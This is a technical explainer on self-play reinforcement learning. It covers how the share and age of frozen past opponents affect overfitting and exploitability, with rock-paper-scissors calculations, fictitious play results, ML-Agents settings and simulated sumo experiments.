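# Frozen historical opponents in self-play, and how their share of training games affects overfitting

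## What a frozen opponent is and how its share of training is set

Self-play trains a computer program at a competitive game by having it play copies of itself. Cohen (2020), in *Training intelligent adversaries using self-play with ML-Agents*, traces the method from Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s and Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program of 1995 to the systems that mastered Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. Many systems save snapshots of the program at intervals and play some of the training games against them. A snapshot used this way is a frozen opponent, meaning that it plays but no longer learns. The historical-opponent ratio, h, is the fraction of training games played against snapshots, so at h = 0.2 the program plays one game in five against a past version and the rest against its current self.

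The ratio matters because playing old versions too rarely or too often can hurt the program. A program that plays only its current self may lose the ability to beat strategies it has stopped using, or develop habits that work against nobody else. If it plays the same few old versions too often, it may become good at beating only those versions.

The programs in this report learn by reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. After each batch of experience, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to increase its expected total reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each possible action. Freezing an agent means keeping that network's weights fixed.

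### The opponent as part of the task

To the learner, an opponent is part of the environment, like gravity or the height of the net. In Cohen's example, a tennis agent hits the same shot against three opponents. The strong one returns a winner, the weak one hits the ball into the net, and the equal one keeps the rally going. The same shot therefore leads to different outcomes and rewards depending on the opponent.

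Standard reinforcement learning algorithms assume that a given action in a given situation always has the same distribution of consequences. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, show why a frozen opponent satisfies this assumption. Let P(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the learner plays a and the opponent plays b. If the opponent chooses b with fixed probabilities π(b | s), the learner can average over them:

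P̃(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Because P̃ includes the opponent's behavior, the learner faces an ordinary one-player problem. A frozen opponent that returns 70% of balls to the left is, for the learner, much like a steady wind. When the opponent is also learning, its policy π changes after every update, so P̃ changes too, and what the learner learned from last week's games may be wrong today even though the rules of tennis are the same.

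Freezing opponents slows this movement but does not stop it. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, 2020) points out that each frozen opponent is a stationary problem on its own, but that how often the learner meets each one keeps changing as snapshots are added.

### The mixture of present and past

Let π be the current agent and s₁, …, sₙ the snapshots in the opponent pool. Before a game, the training program draws an opponent from the mixture

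q = (1 − h) · π + h · (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ)

where the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The mixture is a lottery over whole opponents: in any one game the learner faces either its twin or a single snapshot, never a blend of them. With h = 0.2 and ten equally weighted snapshots, the twin gets 80% of the games and each snapshot 2%.

Suppose a change in the learner's play gains g per game against the twin, loses l per game against one snapshot, and makes no difference otherwise. The change raises the average reward whenever (1 − h) · g > h · wᵢ · l. With that snapshot in 2% of games, this becomes 0.8g > 0.02l, so the change raises the reward as long as l is less than forty times g. If the change loses l against all ten snapshots, l must be less than four times g. A single old strategy in a varied pool therefore has little influence on the learner, and how well the agent remembers it depends on more than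 h.

In their general framework, Hernandez and colleagues call the set of available policies the menagerie. A sampling distribution picks the opponents for each game, and a gating function decides after the game whether the current policy enters the menagerie and which old ones leave. In plain self-play, which they call naive, the gating function keeps only the newest policy. The ratio h and the weights are part of the sampling distribution, and the gating function covers the rate of saving and the rule for discarding. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the common methods in a similar way. For instance, fictitious self-play gives every past version the same weight, and prioritised fictitious self-play bases each version's weight on the learner's win rate against it.

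Many published methods have no separate parameter for h, so a stated percentage may refer to something else. Rho and colleagues, who train simulated robots to wrestle, fence and box, choose the newest checkpoint as the opponent with probability p between 0.6 and 0.8 and spread the rest evenly over older ones. The newest checkpoint is also frozen, and because they save one only every 2,000 updates, it can be nearly that many updates old. Strictly, then, every game in their training is against a snapshot and h is 1, not the 0.2 to 0.4 that p suggests.

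### The settings around the ratio

ML-Agents, a toolkit from the game-engine company Unity for training agents in games, lets the user set each of these choices as a number. The figures here come from Unity's *Training Configuration File*.

| Setting | Default | Typical range | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| play_against_latest_model_ratio | 0.5 | 0 to 1 | Probability that the next opponent is the latest policy, so 1 − h |
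| save_steps | 20,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Learner's steps between snapshots |
| window | 10 | 5 to 30 | Number of recent snapshots in the pool |
| swap_steps | 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Opponent's steps before a new opponent comes in |
| team_change | 5 × save_steps | 4 to 10 × save_steps | Learner's steps before the other side takes its turn to learn |

So h is 0.5 by default. According to Unity, playing more games against the latest policy makes learning less stable, but the agent faces steadily harder opponents and may end up stronger. Unity gives a typical range of 0 to 1, which covers every possible value and so doesn't help in choosing one.

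Ten snapshots taken 20,000 steps apart cover the last 200,000 steps. Near the end of a run of the default length, 500,000 steps, an agent can therefore no longer face any opponent from the first 300,000, whatever the value of h. Doubling either the window or the interval would double how far back the pool reaches. A wider window halves the weight of each snapshot, while a longer interval doesn't change the weights but puts more learning between one snapshot and the next.

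ML-Agents draws snapshots from the window with equal probability. Hernandez and colleagues show that equal weights favour the earliest versions when the pool keeps every snapshot, because early snapshots are eligible for longer. In a run that adds one snapshot per game for 500 games, the first plays about 6.8 games on average, the 250th about 0.7, and the last almost none. The early snapshots often play close to randomly. Hernandez and colleagues tried a correction that favours recent versions, but it brought back the cycling they had seen in naive self-play.

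McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026) set the same controls quite differently in *FootsiesGym*, a benchmark built on a simple fighting game. They give 80% of games to the current policy, so h is 0.2. They save a snapshot every 614,400 steps, or about 40 over a run of 25 million, and keep up to 16 at a time. Once the pool is full, a random procedure decides which snapshots stay, so the pool can span the whole run. The sampling weights favour snapshots that the learner tends to lose to.

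The last setting is how long the agent plays the same opponent before a swap. Unity warns that a longer period makes training more stable but risks overfitting to that opponent, so that after a swap the agent "may lose more often than expected". The toolkit's standard learning algorithm, PPO, collects 10,240 steps of experience before each round of updates. In a one-on-one game, an opponent therefore lasts for about one round at the default setting and about ten at the top of the typical range.

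How long each opponent stays also affects what h means in practice. Unity's published code draws between past and present opponents at each swap, not at each game, and even the "latest" opponent is a fixed copy until the next swap. A default run has about 50 draws, enough for the realised share to land fairly near 0.5. With swaps every 100,000 steps, a run has only about five draws, and in more than a third of such runs at least four would go the same way. Rho and colleagues reduce this variation by splitting 4,096 parallel games into ten groups, each with its own opponent, and redrawing the opponents every 200 updates.

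### Overfitting to the twin and to the pool

An agent overfits to an opponent when its results improve against the opponents it trains with and get worse against others. With too little history in training, it overfits to the current copy of itself. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier ones. This is false in games with cycles, where strategies beat one another in a circle as in rock-paper-scissors. The learning process does not correct the problem by itself. Rudolph, Lichtle and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that naive self-play with the usual algorithms generally cycles or diverges instead of settling. A milder problem arises when neither copy uses a certain attack, because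 neither then loses games for dropping the defence against it.

An agent that trains too often against a narrow set of snapshots overfits to that set. The set may be narrow because it is small, or because its members all play alike, as snapshots a few updates apart usually do. Hernandez and colleagues saw something similar in ten-round rock-paper-scissors, where players could recall the last three rounds. Agents that trained against the more recent half of their own history beat the versions inside that half and lost to the ones just outside it. Agents that trained against their full history beat most of their earlier versions. The win rates come from one training run per method and 30 games per figure, so any single figure could be off by ten points or more. The two methods differed in how far back the pool reached, since nearly all the games in both were against frozen versions. The half-history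 agent had trained earlier against the versions that later beat it, so this is a case of forgetting as much as of overfitting.

Raising h reduces overfitting to the twin, but if the pool is narrow it worsens overfitting to the pool. It also takes training time, and *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that games against past versions that are far too weak or too strong teach the learner little. Some games may not need past opponents. *GARIP* (2026) reports that in one board game without cycles, plain self-play produced the least exploitable agent of all the methods compared.

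### Why an even score is uninformative

The training win rate is nearly useless for tracking progress in self-play, because two identical players split their games evenly at any skill level. Adding snapshots helps only a little. If a share h of games is played against the snapshot pool and W is the agent's win rate in those games, counting draws as half, the overall training win rate is (1 − h)/2 + h · W. With h = 0.2, a fall in W from 70% to 50% lowers the overall rate only from 54% to 50%, which is easy to mistake for noise. Overfitting to the pool is even harder to spot, because it raises W and so looks like progress. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) describes an agent in a competitive painting game whose results against a random player collapsed while its self-play win rate showed no sign of the problem.

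### Tests of a trained agent

Matches against snapshots are the easiest test to run. Researchers save the agent at many points in training, play every version against every other, and tabulate the win rates. If training went well, each version beats the earlier ones and loses to the later ones. Blocks of losses to old versions suggest forgetting or a cycle. However, the agent has usually met these opponents in training. Rho and colleagues found that their final agents won or drew more than half their games against every saved version, and concluded that the agents had not overfitted to any particular one, but all of those versions had been in the training pool. Their only test with unfamiliar opponents was twenty games of simulated sumo against four people, who won two of them.

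Matches between separate training runs are a fairer test because agents from different runs have never played each other, though they may share blind spots if the same method produced them. Held-out opponents, used only in testing, can be scripted programs, agents from other methods or people. Their value depends on how much skill it takes to beat them. McDonald and colleagues tested their fighting agents against one player that pressed buttons at random and another that did nothing. All four of their training methods scored about equally well against the random player. The agents became less inclined to attack a motionless opponent as training went on, so their results against the idle player fell short for a reason that had little to do with skill.

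Exploitability is a stricter standard. It is the most that an adversary who knows a strategy can win against it, beyond the value of the game:

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

Here u is the adversary's average payoff and v is its expected payoff against perfect play, which is zero in a symmetric game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, because paper wins every time, while choosing each move with probability one third has an exploitability of 0. In games too large for an exact calculation, researchers freeze the agent and train a new one to beat it. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, because a better adversary might win more.

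Exploitability and direct matches can give very different comparisons of two methods. *NashDreamer* (2026) compared two methods in Goofspiel, a card game of simultaneous bids, and found no detectable difference over millions of games between them. A search for the best response reached 0.168 against one and 0.356 against the other. *FootsiesGym* compared four methods, two of which differ only in h. One plays every game against the current policy, and the other plays 20% of its games against snapshots. The method with snapshots did better in direct matches, but dedicated adversaries did not do significantly worse against it. With five runs per method, a modest difference could have gone undetected. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a win in direct matches as proof of robustness.

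Elo ratings, the system used in chess, summarize each player's results as one number. The expected score of player A against player B is 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)), where R_A and R_B are their ratings, so a lead of 300 points corresponds to winning about 85% of the time. After each game the winner takes points from the loser, and more if the win was unexpected. Unity's *ELO Rating System* gives an example in which two players start at 1200, and the winner rises to 1208 while the loser drops to 1192. ML-Agents reports the learner's rating during training, but in a symmetric game this rating changes only with results against the snapshots in the window, because the learner and its current copy share one entry and the gains and losses between them cancel.

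A single number per player also cannot represent a cycle. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, observe that rock, paper and scissors all receive the same Elo rating, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock. They found a real cycle among Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second beat a program called Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

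Copies also distort the ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent's rating rises if the comparison includes many copies of an opponent it beats, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) shows that the errors in Elo's predictions can grow quickly as near-copies are added. Snapshots from a single run are near-copies of one another, so an Elo curve over such a pool depends partly on how often the designer saved them.

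## A worked example in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors can be solved by hand, and its three moves form the simplest possible cycle. A win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The uniform strategy, u, plays each move a third of the time and cannot be exploited.

Suppose the learner meets its current self with probability 1 − h and a frozen pool with probability h. Each game lasts one move, so only the pool's average strategy matters. Call it f. If the learner plays the strategy x, its average opponent plays

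q = (1 − h) · x + h · f

This mixture, q, plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities q_R, q_P and q_S. Against q, rock earns q_S − q_P on average, paper earns q_R − q_S, and scissors earns q_P − q_R. The learner is at a rest point when no change in its play would raise its average result against q.

### A pool that always plays rock

A learner that uses all three moves is at rest only if they earn the same, because otherwise it would gain by playing the best one more often. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so each of them must be zero, and q must be uniform. Setting q = u and solving for x gives

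x = u − (h / (1 − h)) · (f − u)

The learner departs from uniform play in the opposite direction to the pool. If the pool always plays rock, the mixture contains too much rock, and the learner compensates by playing rock less than a third of the time.

| h | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.259 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.25 |
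| 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.476 | 0.476 | 0.43 |
| Above 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the rows from 0.1 to 0.3, the best reply to the learner is scissors, which wins h/(1 − h) per game. This weakness doesn't show up in the training results. The learner plays paper and scissors equally often, so it breaks even against the rock player, as it always does against its twin. By the strict definition, the learner has not overfitted to the pool, because it gains nothing there. It is exploitable only because its own play has to balance the pool's.

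Above h = 1/3, the learner can no longer balance the mixture, because the pool alone supplies more than a third of rock. Paper earns more than scissors whenever q_R − q_S > q_P − q_R. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, this condition reduces to q_R > 1/3, which now holds whatever the learner does. The learner therefore stops playing scissors, and since the pool never plays scissors either, q_S = 0. Rock then earns −q_P, which is at most zero, while paper earns q_R, which is more than a third, so the learner stops playing rock too and plays only paper. It has completely overfitted to the pool, since it beats the rock player every time but always loses to scissors. As h crosses 1/3, exploitability jumps from just under 0.5 to 1.

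### Balanced pools and separate adversaries

If the pool is balanced (f = u), the correction term vanishes and the rest point is uniform for every h below 1. At h = 1 the learner faces only the uniform pool, against which every strategy, including always playing rock, earns zero on average, so payoffs don't pull the learner back if it drifts from uniform.

Between these extremes, the exploitability at the rest point is h/(1 − h) times the pool's bias, which is the average loss of the worst reply to the pool. For the all-rock pool, the worst reply is scissors, which loses 1 per game. For a pool that plays 50% rock, 30% paper and 20% scissors, scissors is still the worst reply but loses only 0.2. The learner's exploitability is then 0.05 instead of 0.25 at h = 0.2, and 0.2 instead of 1 at h = 0.5. The formula holds for this pool up to h = 2/3, where the pool's rock alone makes up a third of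 the mixture. Exploitability therefore stays low if the pool is nearly balanced or the learner seldom plays against it.

The calculation assumes that the learner cannot identify its opponent. Hernandez and colleagues point out that the training program has the opponent's identity and could pass it to the learner as a label. The learner could then play paper against the rock player and the uniform strategy against a copy of itself, and the pool would no longer distort its play against other opponents.

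The damage also depends on the learner having to act as its own opponent. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes a closely related set-up, the restricted Nash response, in which the opponent follows a fixed strategy with probability p and is otherwise controlled by a separate adversary that plays as well as it can against the learner. If the fixed strategy is always rock and p is below 1/3, the adversary plays less rock to balance the mixture, and the learner stays uniform with an exploitability of 0. For p between 1/3 and 2/3, the learner plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds, which wins 2/3 per game from the rock player at an exploitability of 1/3. Above 2/3, it plays only paper. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling* (2014) uses p to set the balance between exploiting a known opponent and being exploited, and notes that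 this method gives the best available trade-off at each value of p. The self-play learner at h = 0.3 makes a much worse trade, with an exploitability of 0.43 and no gain in return.

### Circling around the rest point

A rest point is a point where learning would stop, but the learner may never reach one. For example, when h = 0, the only rest point is the uniform strategy, but a learner that always switches to the best reply to its current self cycles forever from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock.

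Smaller steps do not fix this. Suppose the learner starts at 40% rock, 30% paper and 30% scissors, and each update adds a tenth of a move's payoff to that move's probability. Against its own mixture, rock earns 0, paper +0.1 and scissors −0.1, so after one update the learner plays 40% rock, 31% paper and 29% scissors. It drifts toward paper, then scissors, then back toward rock, taking about 37 updates per lap. Its distance from uniform grows slightly with each update, by a factor of about 1.7 per lap, and after a little over three laps it stops playing one of the moves. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) cites a general result that learners with a constant step size move away from a mixed equilibrium and toward the edge of the strategy space.

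Adding a fixed pool doesn't stop the circling. The payoffs against a fixed pool never change, so they move the centre of the circle to the rest point in the table and multiply the learner's speed by 1 − h. At h = 0.2 the learner still spirals outward, with its distance from the centre growing by a factor of about 1.5 per lap, but the centre is now an exploitable strategy.

How much of this carries over to another game depends on how cyclic that game is. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proves that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, each agent has a rating, and the result between two agents is the difference in their ratings. The best strategy is then the same against every opponent, so a biased training pool does no harm. In a purely cyclic game, such as rock-paper-scissors, every agent's wins against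 some opponents are offset by losses against others. Most games have some of both, so the figures above are close to a worst case.

Even in a game without cycles, much weaker snapshots teach the learner little. If win probabilities follow Elo's formula, a small improvement in skill raises the win rate in proportion to P(1 − P), where P is the chance of winning, so at P = 0.99 the gain is about 25 times smaller than in an even match.

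### Fictitious play

Fictitious play, in which a learner plays only against its past, is a counterexample to the claim that more history always means more overfitting. George Brown described the method in a 1949 report for the RAND Corporation and published it in 1951. In each round, each player picks the best reply to the average of everything its opponent has played. When one learner plays both sides, this is self-play at h = 1 with a pool that keeps every past response at equal weight.

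Suppose the learner plays rock in round 1 and keeps its current move when there is a tie for the best score. The pool then contains only rock, so the learner plays paper in round 2. Against the resulting pool of one rock and one paper, paper has a total score of +1, scissors 0 and rock −1, so the learner plays paper again in round 3. Paper and scissors are now tied at +1, so it plays paper in round 4. Scissors then leads paper by 2 to 1, and the learner switches to scissors in round 5.

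| Rounds | Response | Pool at the end (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the pool's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| 2–4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | 0.50 |
| 5–10 | Scissors | 1, 3, 6 | 0.30 |
| 11–19 | Rock | 10, 3, 6 | 0.21 |
| 20–31 | Paper | 10, 15, 6 | 0.16 |
| 32–46 | Scissors | 10, 15, 21 | 0.13 |
| 47–64 | Rock | 28, 15, 21 | 0.11 |

The learner still goes round the cycle, and from the third run on, each run is three rounds longer than the one before. But the pool's average moves toward uniform play, because any overrepresented move draws a long run of replies, which then enter the pool and offset the excess. The learner therefore cannot specialise against a bias in the pool for long.

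This convergence depends on the pool continuing to grow. If the pool holds only the last ten responses, the default window in ML-Agents, the first ten rounds are the same as in the table. After that, the pool drops its oldest response each time it adds a new one, and the learner settles into playing each move for seven rounds in a row. The pool's exploitability then swings between 0.4 and 0.7 indefinitely. These numbers do not transfer directly to a default ML-Agents run, which also plays half its games against the latest policy and whose policies change gradually instead of jumping between pure moves. They do show that dropping old responses is enough to stop the average from converging.

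Julia Robinson's *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game* (1951) proves that fictitious play converges to the value of every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. The proof uses the players' records of past moves to bound the value from above and below, then shows by induction on the size of the game that the gap between the bounds shrinks to zero. If every move becomes a best reply at some point during a long stretch of play, the moves' running payoff totals cannot be far apart, because each changes by at most the largest payoff per round. If some move never becomes a best reply, play proceeds as it would in a smaller game without that move, where the gap is already known to shrink.

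Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that the two players in Brown's original version take turns updating, while in nearly all later work they update together. Robinson's proof covers both versions. The condition that one side's gain is the other's loss matters more, since Berger also mentions Lloyd Shapley's game with three moves per player, in which fictitious play never settles.

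The theorem guarantees that the averages approach the set of Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) shows that in some games with many equilibria, the averages never settle on one. Rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium, so the averages settle on it, with each player choosing each move a third of the time.

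Convergence can be slow. In this example, exploitability after t rounds is roughly √(2/(3t)), so reaching 0.01 takes about 6,700 rounds. Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that in rock-paper-scissors and a family of larger games like it, the average approaches equilibrium at least as fast as 1/√t, up to a constant, regardless of how the players break ties. If the learner in the example switched moves at each tie instead of keeping its move, its runs would stay three rounds long and exploitability would fall faster, like 1/t.

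In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the 1/√t rate holds in every zero-sum game. Wang's *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (2025) disproved this with a ten-move game in which the rate is no better than t^(−1/3), even when no ties occur after the first round. *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) then constructed games with rates of t^(−1/k) for every whole number k from 2 up, with a computer-checked proof. Halving the exploitability takes four times as many rounds in rock-paper-scissors, 16 times as many in their 20-move game, and 256 times as many in their 76-move game. Training against the full history therefore converges to equilibrium in these games, but a training run of practical length may not get close to it.

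### The latest response and the average

Robinson's theorem applies to the average policy. The latest response in the worked example is always a single move, so its exploitability is still 1 in round 64, as in round 1. Even after a million rounds of fictitious play, a designer who kept only the last response would have an agent that always plays the same move.

In rock-paper-scissors, drawing a random response from the pool before each game reproduces the average exactly. Results from Hernandez and colleagues in ten-round rock-paper-scissors suggest that a pool can be strong even when its members are not. They compared the best mixtures of snapshots from each training method. To their surprise, the mixture from naive self-play did better than the one from full-history training, although the individual naive self-play snapshots cycled. Their explanation is that naive self-play quickly produces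 versions of rock, paper and scissors, and that mixtures of the three can imitate almost any strategy in the game. The comparison is based on single training runs.

Storing every snapshot takes a lot of memory when each one is a large neural network. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, avoided this by training a network to imitate the average. In their method, neural fictitious self-play, each agent has two networks. One learns by reinforcement learning to play a best response to the other agents, and the other learns to copy the moves the first has made throughout training. The memory of those moves has limited space, so the agent uses reservoir sampling, which gives every past move an equal chance of still being stored.

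If the agents played only their average strategies, they would generate no new best-response moves to learn from. Each agent therefore uses its best-response network in 10% of games and its average network in the rest. This resembles a historical-opponent ratio of h = 0.9, except that a single network, which keeps learning, represents the whole history.

Heinrich and Silver tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The method reached an exploitability of 0.06, about the same as an exact version without neural networks after 1,000 iterations. They then changed one part at a time. When the memory kept only recent moves instead of a sample of all moves, training diverged, in line with the ten-response pool above. When agents used the best-response network in half of their games, progress stalled.

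Heinrich and Silver also trained agents with DQN, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had a second network record the agents' average play without using it in games. Neither the DQN agents nor their recorded average came close to equilibrium, even with the best settings tried. Heinrich and Silver attributed this to the training data, which came entirely from the agents' latest strategies and so covered a narrow and fast-changing range of situations. In this game, averaging the agents' play afterwards was not enough, and the opponents also had to play the average during training.

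In limit Texas hold'em, a full-sized poker game, the method lost to the three strongest programs from a 2014 competition by between 14 and 52 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. A player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. Heinrich and Silver reported match results for this game, not exploitability. Against one of the programs, the best-response network scored about as well as the average network or better, though less steadily. Theory predicts that the best-response network is the more exploitable of the two, but matches against a single fixed program would not have shown this.

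Qin, Pang and Yu (2019), in *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models*, kept frozen snapshots as opponents but changed the learner. Each iteration adds a frozen policy, trained to beat the learner, to the opponent pool, and the learner trains against all members of the pool with equal probability. They observe that an ordinary network either needs very many games or fails to learn good replies to every member, because each update can overwrite what it learned about earlier opponents. Their learner adds a new sub-network in each iteration and freezes the old ones, and a selector network chooses among the sub-networks at every decision. This reduced forgetting in a small poker game and two grid-based or strategy games.

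Equal weights can also waste many games on far weaker opponents, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes. One version of prioritised fictitious self-play reduces this waste by weighting each snapshot by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's win rate against it. This favours evenly matched opponents, but it also changes the pool's average strategy, so Robinson's proof no longer applies.

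## Simulated sumo wrestlers and the age of the opponent

A pool that keeps every past version of an agent includes versions that could barely play. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early experiment on how far back the pool should reach. They trained simulated robots to compete in four physical games, including a penalty shoot-out and a form of sumo wrestling.

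The agents train in pairs, playing against each other. In one game, two four-legged robots start face to face, and each tries to run past the other to a goal on the far side. When each robot always played the other's latest version, one became stronger early in training and the other never caught up. Training was more stable when the opponent in each game was a randomly chosen older version.

Bansal and colleagues controlled the age of these old versions with a number δ between 0 and 1. If v is the number of the newest version, the training program picks an opponent uniformly at random from versions δv to v. At δ = 1 the agent meets only the latest version, at δ = 0.5 it meets the more recent half of the history, and at δ = 0 it can meet any version. The range widens during training, whereas the window in ML-Agents always holds the same number of snapshots. Zhang and colleagues call this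 rule δ-uniform self-play, and note that δ = 0 gives fictitious self-play and δ = 1 gives plain self-play.

### The sumo tournament

Bansal and colleagues compared four values of δ in sumo. They used two bodies, a four-legged "ant" with eight powered joints and a humanoid with 17. A wrestler wins by knocking its opponent down or pushing it out of the ring. The winner receives 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. In a draw both receive −1,000, so an agent's expected reward from the contest depends only on how often it wins. For the first 500 training iterations, of about 410,000 steps of experience each, the agents also receive a shrinking bonus for standing up and staying near the centre of the ring.

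For each body, Bansal and colleagues trained one agent at each value of δ and played the four against one another. Because the agents' relative strengths shift during training, the researchers compared the agents at 30 points, 100 iterations apart, after the first 3,000 iterations. At each point, every pair played 800 games. The figures below are averages over an agent's three opponents. The remaining 10% to 25% of games were draws.

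| δ | Oldest opponent available at iteration 3,000 | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Version 3,000 (the latest) | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | Version 2,400 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | Version 1,500 | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.0 | The first version | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Among the humanoids, the agent with δ = 0.5 beat all three others. It won 73% of its games against the agent with δ = 0 and lost 16%. The agent with δ = 0 still beat the agent with δ = 1, which had trained only against the latest version of its opponent, by 55% to 37%. The results contain no cycle, since δ = 0.5 beat 0.8, which beat 0, which beat 1.

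Among the ants, the agent with δ = 0 won about half its games against each of the others and lost no more than a third. The ant that trained against the latest opponent and those with δ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5 were almost exactly even with one another. Bansal and colleagues conclude that training against the latest opponent gives the worst results, which is clear for the humanoid but not for the ant.

### Opponents that fall over

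Bansal and colleagues suggest that an untrained ant, which moves at random, is still a good opponent in a small ring, while an untrained humanoid cannot stand and loses within a few steps. A robot learns very little from beating an opponent that falls over by itself.

A rough calculation shows how much training this could waste. Suppose a humanoid becomes a useful opponent only after 500 iterations, when the standing bonus ends. With δ = 0, half of all games at iteration 1,000 would be against helpless opponents, and a sixth at iteration 3,000. Between iterations 500 and 3,000, the agent would spend about 900 iterations' worth of games on them. With δ = 0.5 it would spend only about 190, because the pool drops all the helpless versions by iteration 1,000. The difference of about 700 iterations is nearly a quarter of the training up to iteration 3,000, so the explanation is plausible, but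 Bansal and colleagues did not test it. A direct test would keep δ at 0 and remove only the first few hundred versions from the pool.

The explanation works less well for the ants. If old ants are useful opponents, the agent with δ = 0.5 should have gained from them too, but it was no better than the agent that had never faced an old opponent. With only one agent per setting, the ant's result at δ = 0 could also be due to a lucky training run. Each pairing played 24,000 games, so the win rates are precise for these agents. But all 30 comparison points come from the same training runs, so they don't measure how much the results would vary if training were repeated.

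### What δ changes

δ controls the age of the opponents, not the share of games against the past. At iteration 3,000 with δ = 0.8, the latest version is one of about 600 in the pool and so gets about one game in 600. At δ = 0.5 and δ = 0 it gets even fewer. The historical-opponent ratio h is therefore 0 when δ = 1 and almost 1 at the three other settings. The humanoid's best value of 0.5 does not mean that half its games were against old versions, although it looks just like the default ratio of 0.5 in ML-Agents.

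Moving from δ = 1 to δ = 0.8 changes both the share and the age of past opponents, so comparing these two settings cannot separate their effects. Across the three lower values, the share stays almost constant, but the average opponent gets older. At iteration 3,000, it is 300 iterations old at δ = 0.8, 750 at δ = 0.5 and 1,500 at δ = 0. A lower δ also puts more versions in the pool, so the agent meets each one less often. None of the four settings resembles training mostly against the current agent, with a minority of games against past versions.

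Rho and colleagues, whose robots include a sumo ant and a boxing humanoid, set the two quantities separately. By the end of training, their pool holds about 35 checkpoints. All but the newest share at most 40% of games, so each old checkpoint gets around 1% or less, and games against a few helpless early humanoids take up little of the training. In boxing, the final agent won more than 80% of its games against every earlier checkpoint, averaged over three training runs, but they did not compare this with a run that used a different sampling rule.

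### Overfitting in long training and the ensemble

Bansal and colleagues found that agents trained for a very long time overfitted to their particular opponent, even when they trained against old versions. They did well against certain kinds of opponent but badly against others, such as agents from a run with a different random starting point. Win rates also rose and fell during training as the agents adapted to each other.

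To reduce overfitting, Bansal and colleagues trained several policies at once. In each game, a policy faces a current or past version of a randomly chosen member of the group, sometimes itself. Bansal and colleagues compare this to training one network on several related tasks, where what it learns on one task helps with the others and reduces overfitting. They varied only the policies' random initial weights and found that this gave enough variety.

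For each body, Bansal and colleagues trained three policies together as an ensemble and three others separately by ordinary self-play. They took the policy with the highest average training reward over the last 500 iterations from each group and played the two against each other, with 800 games for each estimate. The humanoid from the ensemble won significantly more often than the one trained separately. For the ants, the two methods performed about equally well. They suspect that ants from different runs fight too similarly for the variety to matter.

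The two finalists had never met in training, but the test was small, with one finalist per group, and the method of choosing them is questionable. In ordinary self-play, an agent's training reward depends on how weak its own past versions are, so the policy with the highest reward need not be the strongest of the three. The ensemble changed whose past versions an agent met, but opponents still came from the whole history of training. The humanoid's gain is therefore evidence for training against other agents' histories, but it provides little evidence about the best δ or h.

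### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

All these agents played only against agents trained with the same methods. An agent could win such a tournament and still have a weakness that none of the others had learned to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in the agents that Bansal and colleagues had released, which had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion steps against random old versions of their opponents. They froze each agent and trained an adversary for only 20 million steps to beat it.

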